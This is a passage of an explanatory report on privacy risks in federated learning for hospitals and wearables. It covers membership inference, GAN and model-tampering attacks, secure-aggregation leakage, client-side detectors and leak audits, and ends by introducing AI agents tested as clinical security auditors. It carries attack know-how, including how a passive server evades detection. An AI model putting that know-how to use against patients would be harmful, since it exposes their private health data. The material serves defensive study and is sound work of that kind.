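A similar attack shows how much the choice of non-members can matter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Model-Level Membership Privacy Leakage*, 2020) simulated five clients training on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. No two clients had records from the same class, and each declared its classes in advance. The attacker trained a classifier on generated images to predict an image's class, then labelled an image as the victim's training data if the victim had declared the predicted class.

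This attack identifies a record's class, not the individual record. If only one hospital treats tuberculosis, the attack would label every tuberculosis X-ray as that hospital's training data, including X-rays of people who had never been there. Chen and colleagues' test couldn't reveal this error because the non-members all came from other clients, and so from other classes. They also calculated accuracy as the share of the victim's images that the attack labelled correctly, so an attack that labelled every image as the victim's would score 100%. The attack became less effective as the victim held more classes, and they acknowledge that hospitals would normally have some classes in common.

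Generated records also need correct labels. *ALGANs*, a 2022 proposal, points out that labels from the target model can be imprecise when its confidence is low. It instead uses active learning, in which the algorithm selects which examples to have labelled. Ambiguous cases probably matter most for medical data, where the patients most exposed to membership inference tend to be unusual. A generator that learns mainly what is typical of each class may produce few such patients, so reference models trained on its records might work least well on the people at greatest risk.

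Shokri and colleagues showed, without using a GAN, that artificial records can be good enough for some attacks. But a hospital attacking its partners can use its own records for most classes of patient, so a GAN would help it most with the classes it doesn't treat.

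## Why are small hospitals and personal devices more exposed?

A client with few records is more exposed because each record makes up a larger share of its update. A federation with few clients is also more exposed, because each update is combined with fewer others. Watches usually hold few records, while hospitals usually belong to federations with few clients, so it isn't obvious which kind of federation puts people at greater risk.

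### One record among 50 or 5,000

Suppose a hospital's update is a simple average, and each record contributes a number between 0 and 1. Changing one record can move the average by at most 1/50, or 0.02, if the hospital has 50 records, and by at most 0.0002 if it has 5,000.

An attacker has to distinguish this shift from the ordinary variation between groups of patients, which also shrinks as the dataset grows, but more slowly. If the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 50 records typically varies by $0.3/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.042, and an average over 5,000 by 0.0042. One record can therefore shift the small hospital's average by about half the usual variation and the large hospital's by about a twentieth, a tenfold difference for 100 times as many patients.

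The small hospital's disadvantage is in its own update and largely disappears in the shared model. Federated averaging gives hospital $k$ a weight of $n_k/n$, so one of its records can move the shared average by at most

$$\frac{n_k}{n} \times \frac{1}{n_k} = \frac{1}{n}$$

In the pneumonia federation, one X-ray can move the smallest hospital's own average by 1/1,000 and the largest hospital's by 1/6,000, but it can move the shared average by only 1/10,000, whichever hospital it comes from. The main threat to a small hospital is therefore someone who can separate its update from the others, usually the server. Some systems instead give every client equal weight, so one of the smallest hospital's X-rays could move the shared average by 1/3,000, six times as much as one of the largest hospital's.

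A trained network is more complicated than an average, but it also depends more on each record when it has few to learn from, and this shows up as overfitting. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved an exact link between overfitting and the success of a very simple attack. The attacker looks up the model's loss on a record and calls the record a non-member with a probability equal to that loss divided by the largest possible loss, $B$. If half the tested records are members, then

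$$2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1 = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{average loss on new records} - \text{average loss on training records}}{B}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose the loss can't exceed 1 and averages 0.10 on training records and 0.40 on new ones. The gap is 0.30, so the attack is right 65% of the time. It recognises 90% of members but also wrongly flags 60% of non-members. An insurer could do little with such an attack, but a better one may exploit the same overfitting more precisely.

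Yeom and colleagues cite a proof that the gap between training and test loss equals the average amount by which training on a record lowers the model's loss on that record. That amount tends to be larger in a small dataset. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 that fits this pattern. An attacker who could see a client's own model was right about 70% of the images it flagged as members when there were 5,000 training images, and 61% when there were 50,000.

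However, a small gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data doesn't prove that the model is safe. Yeom and colleagues designed a training method that hides membership information in a model's answers to special queries, which only someone with a secret key can make. Image networks trained this way still performed well on new images. The method requires a malicious developer, but it shows that overfitting, though sufficient for a leak, isn't necessary.

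### Why rare patients stay exposed in large datasets

A large dataset protects typical patients more than rare ones. As training goes on, the model fits most records well and their gradients shrink. Suppose each ordinary record among 5,000 contributes 0.01 to the total, while one rare patient, whom the model still gets wrong, contributes 1. The other 4,999 records contribute about 50 together, so the rare patient supplies about 2% of the total, the same share as one of 50 equal records.

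Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, studied how quickly the risk falls as a dataset grows. They took image networks that had already learned from a large general collection and trained them further on a smaller one, without federation. They attacked the results with LiRA and RMIA. In a simplified mathematical version of this setting, LiRA's success against a record $x$ is roughly

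$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \approx \frac{c(x)}{\sqrt{S}}$$

$S$ is the number of training records in the same class as $x$, and $c(x)$ depends on the chosen false-positive rate and on how the record differs from its class average. As in the hospital example, the square root appears because one record's effect shrinks as $1/S$, while the background variation shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{S}$. If an attack's true-positive rate is 10 percentage points above its false-positive rate with 50 patients per class, the difference should be about 1 point with 5,000.

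Under the formula, a large hospital's dataset may do little to protect a rare patient, for two reasons. First, $S$ is the size of the patient's own class, so if only five of 5,000 X-rays show a certain disease, $S$ is 5 for those patients. Second, a patient who looks unlike others with the same diagnosis may have a large $c(x)$. Both reasons are consistent with the results of Knolle and colleagues, who found near-perfect attacks on a few patients in collections of hundreds of thousands of records.

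Experiments on real image collections showed a similar decline in the average risk. The risk to the most exposed record fell more slowly, and Tobaben and colleagues estimate that adequately protecting such records would require an extremely large dataset. They also warn that the pattern might not hold for large networks trained from scratch, which could continue to memorise individual records however large the dataset is.

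### Hiding in a sum

With only two hospitals, secure aggregation can't keep either one's update from the other. Suppose hospital A has 6,000 X-rays and hospital B has 3,000. For one of the model's weights, A sends 0.5 and the new shared value is 0.4. Hospital A can calculate what B sent:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 9{,}000 - 0.5 \times 6{,}000}{3{,}000} = 0.2$$

A can do this for every weight and then try gradient inversion or membership inference on B's complete update. The cryptography has worked correctly, and a stronger version wouldn't help, because A uses only its own update and the result it is supposed to receive.

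In a larger federation, colluding hospitals can subtract their own updates from the sum in the same way, so a client's protection depends on how many of the other clients in the sum aren't colluding.

A security proof for secure aggregation can hold even when a client's update is exposed, because it guarantees only that colluders learn nothing beyond the sum of the honest clients' updates. *An Efficient and Multi-private Key Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2023) describes a method that resists the server colluding with all but two clients, since the colluders then see only the sum of the last two updates. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) proves a guarantee that can hold even if all but one client collude, but the sum is then the remaining client's own update. *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed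 Differential Privacy* (2022) addresses this case by adding random noise, so the colluders learn the last client's update plus whatever noise remains.

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, calculated how much protection a larger group provides. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose $N$ clients' updates vary independently, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Their sum has variance $N\sigma^2$. For someone who already knows one client's update, the remaining variance is $(N-1)\sigma^2$. If the updates follow bell curves, the information the sum gives about that client is

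$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}$$

for each independent direction in which the updates can vary. This is about 0.35 for two clients, 0.026 for 20 and 0.010 for 50, using natural logarithms. Elkordy and colleagues' full limit adds a term for updates that don't follow a bell curve exactly, which also shrinks as the number of clients or the batch size grows. Clients that collude or drop out don't count towards $N$, so a round with ten hospitals gives no more protection than a round with two if eight are colluding.

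The researchers tested this with 2 to 50 clients on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. With more than 20 clients, each taking one training step on a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, the estimated leak from one round fell below 5% of the information in the batch. They estimate that a single image contains 1,403 bits, so 5% of the batch would be about 2,200 bits, more than a whole image contains. The leak may be spread too thinly over the 32 images to be of use to an attacker, but the percentage alone can't rule out that most of it concerns one image.

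Their proof also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same population. A children's hospital among general hospitals would probably get less protection, because the others' updates wouldn't vary in the same ways as its own. The proof assumes an honest server too. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation however many clients take part. MedLeak is one such attack.

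### Hospitals or watches?

Watches may be more exposed because each watch's update usually concerns one person and may be based on only a few dozen recordings. Small batches also make gradient inversion easier.

Devices are also harder to secure. Alhawas and Rassam point to untrusted hardware, unreliable connections and the lack of central control. Limited battery and processing power can rule out heavy cryptography, including some forms of secure aggregation, even though the large number of devices would make secure aggregation effective. The organiser can check who runs a partner hospital, but checking who owns each of a million watches is impractical. An attacker who registers many fake devices could supply most of the updates in a round and subtract them from the sum, leaving the combined update from the real devices.

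A curious server gets many more updates from a hospital than from a watch. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, 71 sites on six continents trained a model to outline brain tumours. In each round, every site made one pass through its data and then sent an update to the server at the University of Pennsylvania.

Elkordy and colleagues found that the leak under secure aggregation grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds a client joins. Their formula can be used to roughly compare hospitals with personal devices. Suppose ten hospitals, each with 5,000 patients, all take part in 100 rounds. In another federation, the server randomly picks 100 of 10,000 watches for each of 100 rounds. If $K$ clients take part in a round, the leak per client is roughly proportional to $1/(K-1)$.

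| | Hospitals | Watches |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in each round | 10 | 100 |
| Rounds each client joins | 100 | 1 on average |
| Relative leak per round | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| Relative leak over all rounds | 11 | 0.010 |
| Total divided by people per client | 0.0022 | 0.010 |

A hospital leaks about 1,100 times as much as a watch, but its leak concerns 5,000 people. Divided equally, the leak per patient is less than a quarter of the leak per watch wearer. This comparison is illustrative, because the formula gives an upper limit and the two models would differ in other ways. Equal division also understates the leak for the patients who matter most, since a rare patient may account for far more than 1/5,000 of the hospital's total.

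Picking fewer watches per round wouldn't change the total much. Each watch would take part less often, but the smaller group would protect it less each time, and the two effects nearly cancel. In this calculation, the total depends mainly on the number of rounds divided by the number of watches in the whole federation.

Larger groups also need less random noise to hide a person. To hide one client's contribution, the noise in the average must be about as large as the biggest change that client could make to it. If each client's contribution is at most 1, that is about 0.1 for ten hospitals and 0.0002 for 5,000 watches in a round. Hiding a watch's contribution also hides its wearer, but the hospitals need noise of 0.1 only to hide a whole hospital.

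This advantage is greatest when the right amount of noise is added once, to the sum of the updates. If each watch instead adds enough noise to hide its own update from the server, the average of 5,000 watches contains about $1/\sqrt{5{,}000}$, or 0.014, of the noise on one update. That is 70 times as much as if the same noise were added once to the sum. *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of local noise on image models and found that the amount needed to stop membership attacks made the models significantly worse.

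### Recognising who wore the device

Movement data from wearables can identify a person even when the model has memorised nothing. In *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested an attack on models that recognise activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. They used five public datasets and treated each person as a client.

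The server sees each client's model before averaging. It has some recordings from the targeted wearer and from other people. It runs these through the target's model and trains a classifier on the predictions, which tend to be more confident for the target's own movements. It then uses the classifier to decide which recordings in a mixed collection came from the target. Half of the collection is the target's, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the attack's accuracy after several rounds for the simpler of the two networks, without defences.

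| Dataset | People | Target and one other person | Target and two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI HAR | 30 | 88% | 71% |
| WISDM | 36 | 85% | 92% |
| HAR70+ (ages 70 to 95) | 18 | 80% | 75% |
| HARTH | 22 | 85% | 83% |
| PAMAP2 | 8 | 77% | 81% |

The attack's accuracy ranged from 66% to 92% across both networks, including in tests with standard precautions against overfitting. It counted as successful whether the target's recordings came from the training data or from data held back, so it doesn't test whether the model trained on a particular recording, although Chen and colleagues call it membership inference. The activity models were almost equally accurate on both kinds of data. On HAR70+, for example, their accuracy was 94.5% on training data and 94.6% on new data. The attack therefore seems to recognise how a person moves rather than which recordings the model has seen.

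This could still harm someone, because a server that obtained an anonymous movement recording might link it to a particular watch, and so to its owner. But the server first needs labelled recordings of the target, and choosing among two or three people is much easier than choosing among thousands. Some results also rest on few recordings. For instance, the percentages for three people on UCI HAR correspond to a test on 79 recordings, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

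People with unusual movements may be easier to recognise. Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki (2025) argue in *FinP* that this puts users with physical disabilities or chronic conditions at greater risk. They study an attack in which the server runs a record through every client's model and attributes it to the client whose model has the lowest loss. If most people's gaits are similar, several models may fit a typical recording about equally well, while only one fits an unusual gait. This could plausibly make the risk unequal, but they mention disability only as an example and did not measure the risk for disabled users.

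*PQFed* (2025), by contrast, reports that membership inference on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits worked about equally well against every client. The differences between clients were smallest with epsilon at 10 or below, which may be because the noise at those settings limits the attack against all of them. A client's average could also hide one very exposed record.

### Testing for a person instead of a record

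Patients often have records at several hospitals, and an attacker may have a different scan from the ones used in training. Suri, Kanani and colleagues designed attacks for this situation in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022). The attacker has some of the target person's data, though not necessarily a record used in training, and tries to determine whether *any* client trained on that person's data.

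Their main attack runs several of the person's records through the shared model and counts how many have a loss below a threshold. A second version counts how often the loss on the person's data falls from one round to the next. To set the thresholds, the attacker needs a few people whose membership it already knows, and a participating hospital can use its own patients as known members.

The researchers tested the attacks on FEMNIST, a collection of letters and digits handwritten by 3,500 people. They spread the writing of 1,750 people across 16 simulated organisations and kept the other 1,750 out. Each member had about 140 images. Half went into training, and the attacker could use the other half.

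The first attack was right about 82% of the time. It identified 89% of members, and 79% of the people it flagged were members, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 24% of non-members. If only 1% of a city's residents were in the training data, the attack would flag about 27 people for every member it found. The result is therefore good evidence that the shared model reveals something about people, but not that the attack could pick patients out of a large population.

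Suri and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.83 for the attack. F1 combines the share of members found with the share of flagged people who are members. Flagging everyone in this test would score 0.67, which is a fairer baseline than zero. The score stayed fairly high when the attacker knew the membership of only five people, but it was close to guessing when the attacker knew the membership of only one.

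The attack worked better against the shared model than against the models each organisation trained alone. The shared model was about as exposed as one trained on pooled data. A patient with a few scans at each of several hospitals could therefore be easier to detect in the model the hospitals train together than in any one hospital's model. This problem is specific to federations of institutions, since a person's watch data normally stays with one client.

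The attack failed on a second dataset of lines spoken by 660 characters from Shakespeare's plays. It was right 50% of the time using new lines and 51% using the training lines. The model predicted the next letter, and the characters use letters in much the same way, so its loss was almost identical for members and non-members. Handwriting differs far more from person to person. Medical data may fall anywhere between the two, so a result for heart rhythms might be a poor guide to the risk for routine blood tests.

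The FEMNIST test also supports the argument about noise. With epsilon at 4, noise that hid each organisation made the attack no better than guessing, but because there were only 16 organisations, it also cut the model's accuracy at reading handwriting from 92% to 41%. Noise that hid each *person* left accuracy at about 82%, but the attack was still right 65% of the time.

*Subject-Level Membership Inference Attack via Data Augmentation and Model Discrepancy* (Liu, Jiang and Zhu, 2023) extended this work to identify which organisations trained on a person's data, even if several did.

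### Has anyone compared the two settings?

Few experiments vary the number of clients and the amount of data per client separately, as researchers would need to do to compare hospitals with watches. When Zhu and colleagues tested FedMIA with up to 30 clients, the attack worked better as the number of clients increased. But dividing a fixed collection among more clients leaves each with fewer images and gives the server more updates to compare. Either change could explain the result.

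*Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (2026) has a similar problem. It uses LiRA to attack models trained on aerial and satellite images, with 10 clients on one dataset and 20 on another. The 20-client federation also trained for four passes per round instead of two, so a difference between the results could come from the images, the number of clients or the extra training.

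Elkordy and colleagues separated the two factors by dividing each training set into 50 equal parts, one per client, and changing only how many clients took part. With more clients, the sum of the updates leaked less, as their formula predicts. This result applies to secure aggregation, where the server sees only the sum, so it doesn't contradict the FedMIA result, which depends on seeing individual updates. A larger group can reduce the leak from the sum while giving a server that sees each update a better basis for comparing them.

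Suri and colleagues varied more factors at once, in 720 simulated federations with artificial data. They tried 10 and 100 clients, with 10 to 500 people and 500 to 10,000 records per client. The attack did no better than guessing in half the federations, but its F1 score reached about 0.95 in others. The most exposed models had several layers, trained for at least 20 rounds, and used records with 1,000 values each, many of them repeated. When each client had ten people, the risk was higher in federations with fewer people overall. When each client had 100 or 500 people, the risk rose with the number of records per person.

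These results suggest that combining a small group of patients with many detailed measurements of each is risky, and many studies of rare diseases do this. However, the attacker in these simulations already knew whether a large number of people were in the training data. Every client also held data from at least ten people, so none of the 720 federations resembled a network of personal watches.

None of these experiments compares the two settings directly. Researchers study a model's accuracy and training speed more often than privacy, but *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how data affect federated training, found little systematic work on how the two settings affect either one.

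FEMNIST would suit a direct test. Researchers usually treat each writer as a separate device, while Suri and colleagues spread the same writers across 16 organisations. Someone could train one model each way on the same 1,750 people, stop when both reach the same accuracy, and run the same attack on each person. Repeating the test with and without secure aggregation would show how much of any difference comes from the number of clients and how much from the server seeing each client's update separately.

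## Can anyone detect these attacks?

A hospital can watch the training for signs of interference. In tests on ordinary photographs, researchers have caught nearly every tampered model this way. But nobody can catch a server that follows the protocol and studies the updates afterwards, because this doesn't change the training. A federation therefore also has to test how much its model leaks, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

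### Why a passive attack leaves no trace

An honest-but-curious server averages the updates and sends back the new model exactly as it would if it had no interest in the patients. It can run FedMIA or gradient inversion on saved copies of the updates, months later if it likes. Whatever a hospital observes during training is equally likely with and without the attack, so for any detector that relies on those observations,

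$$\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack}] = \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{no attack}]$$

A passive server sends clients the same messages as an honest one. A detector that relies on those messages and raises an alarm in 5% of honest federations will therefore also raise one in 5% of federations under passive attack, which is no better than guessing. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason why passive servers are harder to detect. The same reasoning applies to the passive version of mGAN-AI, which Wang and colleagues call "invisible" because the server trains its GAN without altering the shared model.

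Evidence of a passive attack would have to come from somewhere else, such as the server's logs or an employee who reports it. Hospitals may have no right to inspect the server if another organisation runs it.

Someone who makes a single query to the finished model is just as hard to spot, because an insurer checking an X-ray sends the same query a doctor would. Attacks that use many related queries are easier to spot. Gomes, Mendes and Vilela (2025), in *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, describe a detector by Ko and colleagues that flags a query if it is too similar to earlier ones. It might flag the blurring attack, which submits increasingly blocky copies of one image, but it might also flag a doctor who checks the same patient's lungs every day. A client has its own copy of the model, so nobody else sees its queries.

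### Checking the model the server sends

A malicious server has to change something it sends to the hospitals, so they have something to check. MedLeak, for example, adds a layer to the model. Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Hear No Evil* that the attack fails if each hospital builds the network from the agreed design and takes only the weights from the server. Common software then reports an error or ignores the extra layer. This precaution takes almost no effort, but it doesn't help a hospital that accepts both the design and the weights from the server.

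If the server alters only the weights, the hospital needs statistical checks. Carletti and colleagues propose three, which a client can run without changing the training protocol.

**Improbable weights can reveal an attack.** In the earlier example, the server separated two patients with neurons that all measured age but had different cut-offs. The weights of such neurons are nearly identical, and their biases rise in regular steps. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce this pattern.

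**Compare losses with the previous round.** The hospital keeps its own model from the last round it took part in and runs both models on its records. With the standard settings, it refuses to train if at least two of these are true:

- The highest loss is above 10 and has grown more than tenfold.
- More than 10% of records have a loss over three standard deviations above the old average.
- The 95th percentile of the losses has more than tripled.
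- The losses vary over 1.5 times as much, relative to their average.

Suppose a hospital's losses averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the new model, 15% of its X-rays have a loss above 0.5, and the 95th percentile of the losses has risen from 0.4 to 1.6. The second and third conditions are met, so the hospital skips the round.

A hospital can **compare its gradients with those from the previous round**, because some crafted models produce unusually small gradients on most records. It refuses to train if at least two of these are true: the gradients' average size has halved, their spread has fallen by a fifth, and their average size is below a tenth of what it was.

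Carletti and colleagues tested the three checks together against four attacks, in federations of 10 and 100 clients with uneven data. They ran 22 combinations of attack, image collection and federation size, ten times each, and caught every tampered model. In 19 of the 22 combinations, the checks raised false alarms in fewer than 1% of honest rounds. In the other three, the rates were 34%, 24% and 7%, all with ten clients, the size closer to a group of hospitals. With less sensitive settings, the two highest rates fell to about 4%, and the checks still caught nearly every attack.

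With a 4% false-alarm rate, a hospital would get about eight false alarms over 200 honest rounds. If one server in 100 were malicious and attacked a given hospital in a single round, there would be roughly 800 false alarms for each real one. An alarm is therefore weak evidence against the server, but a hospital can still reasonably respond by sitting out the round, since missing eight rounds out of 200 does little harm. With a 34% false-alarm rate, it would miss 68 rounds.

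All of these tests used small photographs, digits or pictures of clothing, so the false-alarm rate on medical scans is unknown.

In Wang and Li's check, the client takes five practice steps on 128 of its own records and measures, in standard deviations, how abruptly the weights and internal values of a few vulnerable layers change. This takes less than a second. An untampered network's scores stayed below 4,000 throughout training, while one tampered network's highest score was almost 100 billion. Wang and Li mainly report scores like these, though, rather than rates of detection and false alarms.

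They also argue that clients may not strictly need a detector, because in realistic training these attacks can't be both highly effective and hard to notice. One reason they give is that the stealthiest attack they examined depends on batch normalisation, which they call outdated. This is less reassuring for hospitals, which often use networks that contain batch normalisation, such as DenseNet121. Their other reason is stronger for most federations: several local training steps overwrite the server's changes. But this doesn't apply to MedLeak, which still worked after five local steps, so hospitals have to rely on checking the network's design to protect against it.

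### When the server alters a single neuron

A server can also tamper on a much smaller scale. Gomes and colleagues studied an attack in which the server alters one or two neurons to learn a missing fact about a target record, such as a person's gender. They used celebrity photographs and data from people's phones to test three ways for clients to detect the attack.

In the most successful detection method, the client compares the distribution of each neuron's weights with the previous round's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the KL in the Jensen–Shannon measure for tables). If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the client restores the neuron's old weights and continues training. This caught almost every attack and left the server's inferences no better than guessing. The false-alarm rate was close to zero, but the researchers had tuned the threshold for the purpose. Even without an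 attack, weights change a lot in the first few rounds, so the threshold has to start higher and come down. Gomes and colleagues leave the method for setting it to future work.

The other two detectors raise an alarm when the model's accuracy or AUC on the client's own data drops suddenly. Here AUC measures how well the model does its ordinary task, not how well an attack works. A client that gets an alarm leaves the federation.

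| Detector | Who runs it | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carletti and colleagues, standard settings | Client | All | 0% to 34% of honest rounds |
| Gomes and colleagues, neuron weights | Client | Nearly all | Nearly 0% of honest neurons |
| Gomes and colleagues, drop in AUC | Client | About 90% on phone data, all on photographs | About 3% of users on phone data, none on photographs |

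The false-alarm rates measure different things. A layer may have hundreds of neurons, so even a small rate per neuron could mean a false alarm in many rounds, although each would undo only one neuron's latest training. A false alarm from the AUC monitor removes a participant from the federation.

Some attacks are designed to pass checks like these, so a clean result rules out only the kinds of tampering that the check can detect.

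Hospitals could also check whether they all received the same model. In Carletti and colleagues' tests, the server sent the crafted model only to its victims, and MedLeak also sends its target a different version. If every hospital computed a short digital fingerprint of its copy and exchanged it directly with the others, any difference would expose the server. This check should raise almost no false alarms, because an honest server sends everyone the same model. It would miss a server that sent the same crafted model to everyone.

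### Spotting a hospital that runs the GAN attack

A client running the GAN attack also has to alter its own update. Because it trains on falsely labelled fakes, its version of the model may be unusually bad at recognising the disease the fakes imitate, such as tuberculosis. The server could notice this if it tested each hospital's version on a few X-rays of its own.

*DeGain* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for traces of the attack in the weights instead. Before combining the updates, the server extracts features from each client's model and uses a second classifier, trained to tell tampered models from untampered ones, to exclude the attacker's update. The detector was up to 90% accurate on handwritten digits and the AT&T face photographs, the collections Hitaj and colleagues used to demonstrate the attack. Chen and colleagues also report that it defeated the attack with almost no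 effect on the shared model.

An accuracy of 90% doesn't measure how often the detector flags honest clients. Suppose it misclassified 10% of honest updates and 10% of malicious ones. In a federation of 20 hospitals with one attacker, it would flag about 90 of the attacker's updates over 100 rounds, but also about 190 honest ones. The server could still identify the attacker by counting each hospital's flags, since each honest hospital would have only about ten. That works only if the false flags are spread randomly across the honest hospitals.

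Wu and colleagues think their version of the attack, for tables of records, is hard to detect because the attacker behaves like a normal client. Chen and colleagues tested images, so their results don't show whether a server could detect the version for tables.

More detectors exist for data poisoning, in which a client tries to damage the shared model or plant a hidden fault in it. *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) describes one for hospitals that jointly train an image generator. After some warm-up rounds, the server compares the hospitals' reported losses and flags the outliers if they are fewer than half of the hospitals. It also counts how often it has flagged each hospital.

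Results on how quickly a federation detects poisoning don't carry over to privacy attacks. A poisoner wants a lasting effect on the model, so a server that notices after 20 rounds can often restore an earlier version. A privacy attacker may need much less time. MedLeak takes a single round, as Shi and colleagues point out, and once the server has the scans, nobody can take them back. To prevent a leak, a hospital has to spot the crafted model before it sends its update.

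### Unusual hospitals and hidden updates

Most detectors look for a client or a model that differs from the rest, but honest hospitals can also differ a lot. Suppose a children's hospital joins nine general hospitals. The shared model has learned mainly from adults, so it has a higher loss on children's X-rays, and the hospital's updates pull the weights in an unusual direction. A server that flags outliers will flag this hospital in round after round, so requiring several alarms before acting won't prevent the mistake. If the server then gives the hospital's updates less weight, the model will get worse for children, and the hospital will look even more suspicious.

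Similarly, Gomes and colleagues found that their accuracy monitor raised false alarms for about 8% of users on the phone data, which varied a great deal between users, and for none on the photographs, where users' data were alike. A few users whose models performed erratically in early rounds caused most of the false alarms. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also warn that methods of combining updates meant to withstand malicious clients are weaker when data is uneven. Hospitals that treat unusual patients therefore bear the burden of false accusations, and their data may be the most valuable to the federation.

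DeGain also has to examine each client's model, which secure aggregation hides from the server. A federation that uses secure aggregation to protect hospitals from a curious server therefore makes it harder to catch a malicious hospital. Clients can still run checks on the model they receive, because these don't require anyone else's update.

A server may be able to learn something about individual clients even if it sees only the sum of their updates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning (2023)* describes a way to identify clients that are poisoning the model. Suppose the combined update looks abnormal in most rounds that include hospital A and normal in most rounds without it. Hospital A is then the likely cause. This comparison would not work if every hospital took part in every round, as is common in medical federations.

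The same paper uses this approach to identify which clients hold a particular record. A server that can identify a misbehaving hospital despite secure aggregation may therefore also be able to identify which hospital treated a given patient.

### What a lack of reported incidents would show

Researchers ran every attack described so far as an experiment, and it is much harder to establish how often anyone attacks a working medical federation. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, call the prevalence and severity of leaks through clinical models "poorly quantified". They also note that ordinary data breaches are often a simpler way to get the same information. A criminal who can break into a hospital's database has little reason to reconstruct blurred scans from the hospital's model updates.

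That is a better reason to think such attacks are rare than a lack of reports would be. If the chance that someone notices and reports an attack is $r$, the chance of hearing nothing after $n$ separate attacks is

$$(1 - r)^n$$

If people reported half of all attacks, the chance that ten attacks would all go unreported would be about 1 in 1,000. If they reported one in 100, there would be about a 60% chance that fifty attacks would all go unreported. For passive attacks, the reporting rate is probably close to zero. A stolen database may turn up for sale or lead to a ransom demand, but a patient whom an insurer quietly rejects after a membership test has no evidence of an attack to report.

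A lack of reported attacks would be more informative about tampering, but only in federations that check for it. A hospital that trains whatever model it receives wouldn't notice if an attacker had crafted it.

### Testing for leaks before release

An audit tests how much a model would reveal to an attacker, so it doesn't depend on detecting an attack. A hospital is well placed to audit the shared model because it knows which of its patients were in the training data. If it randomly sets some patients aside before training, it can compare them with the patients used in training, without the differences in scanner and population that complicated several earlier tests.

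The audit should report results for each patient, as Knolle and colleagues recommend. Their method would require a federation to repeat its whole training many times with different patients left out, and few federations have the resources to do that.

Planting test records is cheaper. The auditor invents, say, 1,000 records and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After one training run, the auditor attacks the model and checks the guesses against the coin flips. Suppose the attack flags 100 of the 500 records that went in and 5 of the 500 that stayed out. Differential privacy, in its simplest version, limits the ratio of these rates to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so

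$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{100/500}{5/500} = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$$

Allowing for chance lowers this to about 2. If the developers had promised an epsilon of 1, the audit would have found a mistake in their method or their software.

Planted records have to resemble those of the patients at greatest risk. An auditor who plants a thousand typical X-rays would learn little about the risk to someone with a rare disease. Records with deliberately wrong labels are a harsher test, because models tend to memorise them, but they could make a clinical model less accurate. The auditor may therefore want to plant them in the training data for a separate copy of the model, which requires a second training run.

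Models that generate text or records need other tests, because they could reveal a diagnosis outright. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues designed six tests for models trained on sequences of medical codes. They tried the tests on EHRMamba2, which can continue a patient's record from its first few entries. In one test, they gave the model part of a real patient's record, with every code for a sensitive condition removed, and counted how often the model added the condition back. They flagged a patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the generated records.

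| What the attacker knows | Flagged for infectious disease | Flagged for substance abuse | Flagged for mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and similar facts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 6 | 49 | 8 |
| First 20 codes | 8 | 41 | 11 |
| First 50 codes | 23 | 162 | 202 |

An attacker who knew only basic facts about a person learned nothing from the model, and the risk generally rose as the attacker knew more. About 72% of the 202 patients flagged for mental illness had such a diagnosis. But the model can predict a diagnosis correctly without leaking it. In one case it predicted HIV, as a doctor might, after a blood test showed very few of a certain type of immune cell. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little except a history of falls. The second case looks more like a leak, though falls are more common among people who drink heavily.

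To distinguish memorization from medical reasoning, an auditor can give the model similar partial records of patients it never trained on. If it guesses their diagnoses as well as those of patients it trained on, it has probably learned a general pattern. Two of the six tests focus on individual patients to make this distinction.

Another test measures how closely a generated record matches the patient's real one. The closest matches were mostly routine laboratory tests, often with normal results, so a high similarity score didn't mean the model had revealed anything sensitive.

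### AI agents as auditors

Many hospitals have nobody who can run such tests. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, assigned them to three AI models. Each AI model received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions, and could run commands on an isolated computer up to 40 times. Each had to write its own code for four tests, combine the results into a score out of 100 and save a report.

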